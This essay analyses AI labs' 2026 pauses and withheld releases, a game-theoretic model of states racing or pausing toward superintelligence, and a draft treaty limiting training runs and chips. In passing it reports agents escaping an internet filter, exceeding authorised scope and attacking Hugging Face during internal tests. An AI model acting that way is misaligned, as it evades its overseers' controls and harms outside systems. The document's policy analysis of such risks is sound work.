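On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, and other stops followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its August dates. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) covers OpenAI's pause in late September, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) covers its decision to drop a release planned for October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes its August measures, and The Straits Times and a critic's newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, cover the rest.

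| Company, 2026 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | General release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run of this kind |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk training, and hacking tests by outside firms | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from late September | Work with its most capable models that involved tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
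| OpenAI, from late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, planned for October | No new date |
| Anthropic, from November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, from November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

None of these is as broad as the halt in the standing example. OpenAI came closest in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Newspapers reported this as a pause in training, although it may have covered only work in which models used tools. The company set a condition for resuming but no date. The automated grader's misbehaviour on 6 October suggests that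 some of the company's models were using tools within two weeks of the announcement, perhaps outside the terms of the pause.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That protected the public from the model but left the model on the company's computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running in an internal test, so withholding a release does not deal with every danger a lab might see.

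The August pause did OpenAI no obvious harm. GPT-6 Astra came out days after it ended, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. In the autumn, OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models while GPT-6.1 remained unreleased. Anthropic released two on 9 November. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account. Rivals did not wait for OpenAI, but they would probably have released these models anyway, so the releases do not show how much OpenAI lost by holding back.

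The most direct evidence that delaying a model weakens a lab's lead comes from Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. He had a motive to present the company as self-sacrificing, since it was about to sell shares to the public. But the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a four-month delay could easily have that effect.

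Market share is a minor reason to continue compared with the risk of a catastrophe. Losing a lead is a safety reason not to stop only if the company that gains is less careful. Nothing in the events of 2026 shows that users made the world more dangerous by moving from OpenAI to Google or Anthropic that autumn.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a lab has stopped. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run. The author still believes the company moved something, because its share prospectus also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A rival deciding whether to slow down in response would want better proof.

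### When stopping is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest alone would lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. Critics of a moratorium say that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues reply that this depends on how bad a loss of control would be.

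In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −C, where C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win. A winner that raced loses control 15 per cent of the time, and one that paused never does. Pausing slows a state, but it can still win. Each state's chance of winning depends on who is ahead and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty.

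They then calculate how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Let s = 0.85 be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. The state pauses beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

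For two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 for how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds. With σ = 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

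A clear lead changes the result. If one state would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses once C passes 1.4, but the other state pauses only once C passes 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses alone and the other state tries to overtake it. Anthropic's policy is similar, in that the company promises to delay only while it is ahead.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in both states' interest. They think the room for one is limited now but growing, because polls, expert warnings and government action since 2023 suggest that people are taking the danger more seriously.

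Whether the states need an authority depends on the case. If C is high enough that each state pauses whatever the other does, nobody has to give an order. If mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, a trusted announcement and good inspections may be enough, as with the speaker on the table. If both states prefer to race, an order without penalties will fail. For example, if the two equal states put C at 1, a penalty worth 7 per cent of a safe win would keep them paused once both had paused, but stopping either state while the other raced would take about 22 per cent.

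The model overstates how well a state would do by halting alone, because a state that pauses can still win. An equal state that pauses against a racing rival wins 18 per cent of the time, but a lab that gave up large training runs for a decade would have almost no chance. Suppose instead that a state that stops cannot win, and that both states get 0 if both stop. If the value of winning, W, is 1, a state facing a racing rival does better by 0.425 if it races than if it stops. This holds however large the loss from catastrophe, C, because the rival's system brings the same 15 per cent risk either way. If both have stopped, neither gains by starting again once C exceeds 5.7. On these assumptions, even a state terrified of catastrophe would gain by stopping only if the other stopped too.

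This result depends on the assumption that labs are in a single race and only the winner can cause a catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation. If each lab's training runs carry their own risk of disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse, one lab can reduce the total danger by stopping even if its rivals continue. The Hugging Face attack was a danger of that kind, since OpenAI could have ended it alone.

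The model also covers two states rather than five labs, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They assume that both states face the same C, but a lab that sees the danger may be competing with one that does not.

### What a common order would have to cover

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work in the same team as Barnett and Scher, and they draft the kind of treaty that would put the Off Switch to use. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. An American pause alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, they estimate, and a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement probably a couple of years. Their draft would make everyone follow rules on three matters:

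- **Training runs.** The treaty forbids runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on that scale.
- **Chips.** Governments find existing AI chips, track new ones and check how owners use them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
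- **Research.** The treaty restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring. Inspectors rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this.

A lab could apply the training limit to itself, but it could not track its rivals' chips. Research limits are also hard to adopt alone, because a lab that abandons a promising method cannot stop another from finding it. Under the treaty, developers could still run existing models, build safe applications with them, train small models and do research outside the restricted fields. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would forgo useful abilities, that some routes to authoritarian abuse would open, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

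Existing voluntary arrangements commit labs to much less. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord's terms set no limit on training, and no Chinese lab signed it.

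Labs can keep promises such as hiring an auditor without much trust in one another, because a lab that does so loses little if its rival does not. Giving up large training runs is riskier, since a lab may lose its position if its rival continues. Auditors could still make a later agreement on training limits more credible by giving each lab some assurance that the others are complying.

The US government has already gone beyond voluntary arrangements. It made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, then delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because officials found similar abilities in it (Fortune, 2026). Both companies complied, but the orders applied only to American labs and covered access to finished models, not training.

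### Which decisions need a common order

A lab can suspend a run that looks dangerous, withhold a model, search its own records or let evaluators in without being ordered to. OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in 2026 while their rivals kept working. When the danger lies in a lab's own tests, the lab can remove it by stopping them. A lab that sees such a danger and goes ahead cannot plausibly excuse itself by saying that no one had ordered its competitors to stop.

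Nobody has tested whether one lab could stop for years. The longest delay by a single lab in the table lasted about four months, applied only to a release and, by Amodei's account, used up much of Anthropic's lead. The case for ordering all labs to stop for long periods therefore rests on how close they are to one another and on the reasoning that a rival would build the same system. That case is strong for a fixed limit on large training runs and for restricting research that would get round the limit. It is stronger still for tracking chips, which no lab can do for its rivals. It also favours an order that reaches China, because an American one might gain only months.

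A waiting period before a lab uses a new model to help build the next one falls between these cases. Anthropic has shown that a lab can wait 14 days on its own, and Amodei evidently thinks that it should not wait 90 unless others do. A lab with sound judgement might agree with him that 90 days is the right period and still wait only 14, so it has a reason to want a 90-day rule that binds every lab, including itself.
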